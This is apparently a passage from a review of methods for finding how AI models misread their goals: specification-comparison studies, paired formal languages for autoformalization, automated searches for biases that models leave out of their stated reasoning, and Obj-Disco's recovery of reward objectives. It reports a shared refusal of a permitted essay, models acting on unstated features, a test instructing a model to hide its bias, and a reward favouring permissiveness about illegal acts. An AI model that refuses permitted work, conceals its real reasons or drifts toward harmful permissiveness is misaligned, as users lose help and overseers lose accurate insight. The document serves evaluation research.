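Searching only for disagreement between models misses a wrong reading that they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this contradicted the specification, which told models to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and gave a business plan for a tobacco company as an example of a request to fulfil without moral objections. Others might think that the specification's rules on accuracy justified the refusal. Either way, the researchers could find this case only because they also compared the models' answers with the specification.

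Models from different companies can share a reading too, since they may have similar training data. Evaluators should therefore check a random sample of the inputs where the models agree, as well as those where they disagree.

The way the requests were made also limits what the search can find. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, so it may omit values that Claude seldom expressed. The models that wrote the requests refused to write many of the dangerous ones, which left genuine biological and chemical risks underrepresented.

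### Writing the same goal in two formal languages

Disagreement can also appear within a single model when it has to express the goal in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks that a language model translates into logical formulas. Software can then check whether a program satisfies the formula, but the check is useful only if the formula captures what the user meant.

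Taking the most common of several translations is risky because, as in the ambiguous coding exercises, a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. One task asked for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, the model produced the correct formula five times. It produced the same wrong formula, which allowed −1 even when such a position existed, eight times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong formula.

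Dai and colleagues try to prevent these repeated mistakes by constructing two small formal languages for each task. They cut several of the model's formulas into fragments and use the fragments as building blocks. They cut the formulas differently for each language, so that the model cannot convert a formula from one language to the other just by swapping symbols. The model then translates the task separately into each language. The method accepts a formula only if a solver, a program that reasons about logic, proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

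#### An ambiguous empty word

Task 154 in the HumanEval benchmark is to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, appears inside the first. A rotation moves letters from the front of a word to the end, so "bca" is a rotation of "abc". The task description doesn't specify what to do if the second word is empty. The answer could be read as "true", because every word contains the empty word, or as "false", because there is no word to find.

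When Qwen3.6-Flash translated the task directly, 22 of 30 attempts were valid formulas. Thirteen followed the "true" reading, which was the benchmark's answer, and only two followed the "false" reading. But in one of the constructed languages, eight of ten formulas followed the "false" reading, while all ten in the other followed the "true" reading. Someone who looked at only one language would have seen a clear majority and little sign of ambiguity. Comparing the two revealed a specific question that the user could answer.

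This is one case, which the researchers found while checking results by hand, so it does not show how often the method would detect an ambiguity. Many shared mistakes also remain when the language changes. Among pairs of wrong formulas for an expanded version of HumanEval, 25.2% contained the same mistake when both were in the ordinary formal language, compared with 21.9% when they were in different constructed languages. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. A misreading that comes naturally to the model can therefore appear in both languages and pass the check. Disagreement also does not show which reading the user intended.

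### Asking a model which features might matter

An evaluator can ask one model to list features that might affect another model's decisions, rather than waiting for models to disagree. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this and combined it with paired edits to look for features that change a model's decision but that the model does not mention in its written reasoning.

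Their method works in five steps:

1. It groups the inputs into ten clusters by similarity and takes three from each. A proposer model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's decisions, and lists features that might matter. For each feature, it also writes instructions for adding it to an input and removing it.
2. A language model uses these instructions to write two versions of each input. Another model checks whether the edits changed anything else. This check removed 42% of the candidate features.
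3. The tested model makes decisions on the original inputs. The method discards any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The remaining features go through several stages of testing, beginning with 200 inputs and roughly doubling each time. At each stage, McNemar's test compares the number of decisions that flip in each direction.
5. After each stage, the method drops features that the model cited in more than 30% of the flipped pairs. It also drops those that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance with the remaining inputs.

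Testing a feature several times gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result, so the early stages use a much stricter threshold. The final threshold, α, is the one from the Bonferroni correction. When the method has used a share t of the inputs, the p-value must be below

2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that corresponds to α. With 50 features, the threshold is about 0.000003 halfway through and 0.001 at the end. Very strong effects can therefore pass early, and weaker ones need the full data. Together with dropping hopeless features, this saved about a third of the cost of testing everything on every input.

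#### What the proposer found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. The job applications were the résumés Karvonen and Marks had used, and the loan and university applications were artificial. The method flagged 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. Many concerned gender or race, and all of these favoured women or minority groups, which agrees with the earlier hiring study. The table lists the features that earlier manual tests had not covered.

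| Feature | Task | Model | Increase in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 points |
| | | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 points |
| | | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 points |

A loan officer might want a model to approve applicants who can repay, and never think to check whether it rewards polished prose. The proposer model proposed that possibility from a few sample applications, without being given a list of features.

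All 52 effects passed the much stricter test, but only 35 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is probably because the interval formula ignores the pairing, which makes the intervals too wide.

More seriously, some edits changed more than their labels suggest. In one application for a holiday loan, the casual version said that the applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times". The formal version mentioned a "much-needed" holiday that would let the applicant's family recharge. The model approved only the formal version, but it might have been responding to the mention of family. An edit meant to add Spanish fluency also added experience translating documents, which could itself be a qualification.

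The researchers ran a small test with 200 résumés to see whether the effect of Spanish was really an effect of speaking any second language. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin had a large effect on one model. This pattern could mean that the models responded to ethnic associations, but none of the results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The test also left out QwQ-32B, the only model for which the main experiment had reported the effect.

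The new features did not carry over well to other tasks. Spanish had no significant effect on loans in the model tested, and formal writing had none on hiring. An evaluator should therefore repeat the search for each task instead of reusing the features found for an earlier one.

#### What the proposer can miss

The method tests only the features that the proposer suggests. The proposer was instructed to suggest general concepts that a "malicious or biased human" might use, with special attention to things like protected attributes, so it is likely to suggest gender and race. But a model may also respond to something that no human would care about, such as the number of line breaks, which the prompt gives the proposer little reason to suggest. A feature that appears in none of the 30 sample inputs is also harder to guess.

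Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, telling it to hide the reason in 40 cases and state it openly in another 40. The method detected 34 of the hidden biases, and its filter correctly removed all 40 of the stated ones. But they chose the biases from features the method had already suggested, so the test shows that the method usually confirms a suggested feature, but not how often the proposer fails to suggest one.

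Results also varied between runs. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender effect every time, effects of good English and formal writing four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity twice. Evaluators can repeat the search and pool the suggestions, ideally with proposers from different developers. They can also add their own, which the method tests in the same way. But every added feature makes the correction for multiple tests stricter, and with typical sample sizes the method could already miss effects below 4 or 5 points.

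The method also filters out features that the model cites. This suits the researchers' aim of finding hidden influences, but someone who wants to know which reading a model follows needs the openly stated ones too. In the hiring task, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, several times more than any effect in the main results, but the method did not report it because the model cited language skills in 79% of its responses. If a job does not require good English, this may be the most important finding. An evaluator should therefore list the features that the filter removes, and test any that it removed before paired edits had been run on them.

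### Describing what training rewarded

A proposer can also look at how a model changed during training. This can help to explain a reward model, whose scores do not show what it rewards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that approximates the score with a short list of objectives in ordinary language:

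reward(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y) + constant.

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one objective, such as "gives longer answers", and each w is the weight of that objective. A judge model assigns the scores, and linear regression estimates the weights.

Obj-Disco builds the list greedily, which means that it adds whichever objective helps most at each step:

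1. It samples 100 prompts and calculates how badly the current list predicts the rewards for the model's answers.
2. It takes the 25 prompts with the largest errors and shows the proposer how the answers changed across saved versions of the model.
3. The proposer describes the trends it finds in these answers, and each description becomes a candidate objective.
4. Obj-Disco selects the candidate that most reduces the remaining error.
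5. It adds the candidate only if different judge models score it similarly and if the average score follows a simple curve during training. Then it returns to the first step.

Suppose the list contains only "gives longer answers" and "gives clear advice". The reward model gives 0.9 to an answer that explains how to pick a lock, but the prediction based on the list is 0.5. Other answers about breaking the law also score higher than predicted. Because these prompts have large errors, the proposer is likely to receive them next and may suggest "is more willing to discuss illegal acts". If it received 25 random prompts instead, they might include only one such answer, or none.

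To test the lists, Chen and colleagues trained new models on them and scored the results with the original reward. In all settings, these models eventually achieved more than 90% of the reward of a model trained on the original. This is good evidence that the lists captured most of what the reward encouraged, although an average reward, like an average accuracy, can stay high even if a list omits an objective that matters on only a few prompts.

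People found the match less obvious. Participants saw an answer from the original model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, and the answer from the model trained on a list the proposer wrote from a single prompt 27.1% of the time. Chance was 25%.

#### Finding a misaligned objective

The researchers also applied Obj-Disco to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, which they used to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations. One of the three objectives Obj-Disco listed was "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", and the others were longer answers and clearer practical advice. The reward evidently favoured the reading "help with whatever the user asks" over "help without encouraging harm", at least on some prompts. The researchers checked the trained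 model's answers to confirm that it behaved this way.

They ran each method 34 times and had another language model judge whether any of the objectives it found were misaligned.

| Method | Runs that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Selection from a fixed list of 15 objectives | 44.1% |
| Selection from a fixed list of 3 objectives | 23.5% |
| Repeated proposals with filtering | 20.6% |
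| A single prompt with few examples | 5.9% |
| A single prompt | 0% |

Asking a language model once what training rewarded failed in all 34 attempts, so it is a poor substitute for a search guided by errors.

Obj-Disco's advantage over the list of 15 objectives is much less certain. Obj-Disco succeeded in 20 runs and the list in 15, and a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.2. The paper describes the list as manually curated, but according to its appendix, a language model proposed objectives from small samples of answers and the researchers then filtered those objectives. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using a model to propose objectives, and it does not show whether Obj-Disco does better than a list written by experienced people.

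The judge also had to decide what counted as misaligned. Someone who wants a model to discuss crime frankly with novelists or lawyers might not object to a more permissive one. Evaluators should therefore read the objectives instead of relying on the judge's verdict.

Obj-Disco needs the reward scores and saved versions of the model from throughout training, which outside evaluators seldom have. It also looks for behaviour that changed, so if a model followed the wrong reading before this stage of training and kept following it, the answers would show no trend for the proposer to describe. The requirement for a simple curve could exclude behaviour that appeared suddenly or rose and then fell.

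Even in this favourable case, 14 of the 34 runs missed the problem. If each run had an independent 41.2% chance of missing it, three runs would all miss it about 7% of the time, and five about 1%. Repeating the search is therefore worthwhile, but more runs will not find an objective that the proposer cannot suggest or that the judge models cannot recognise in the answers.
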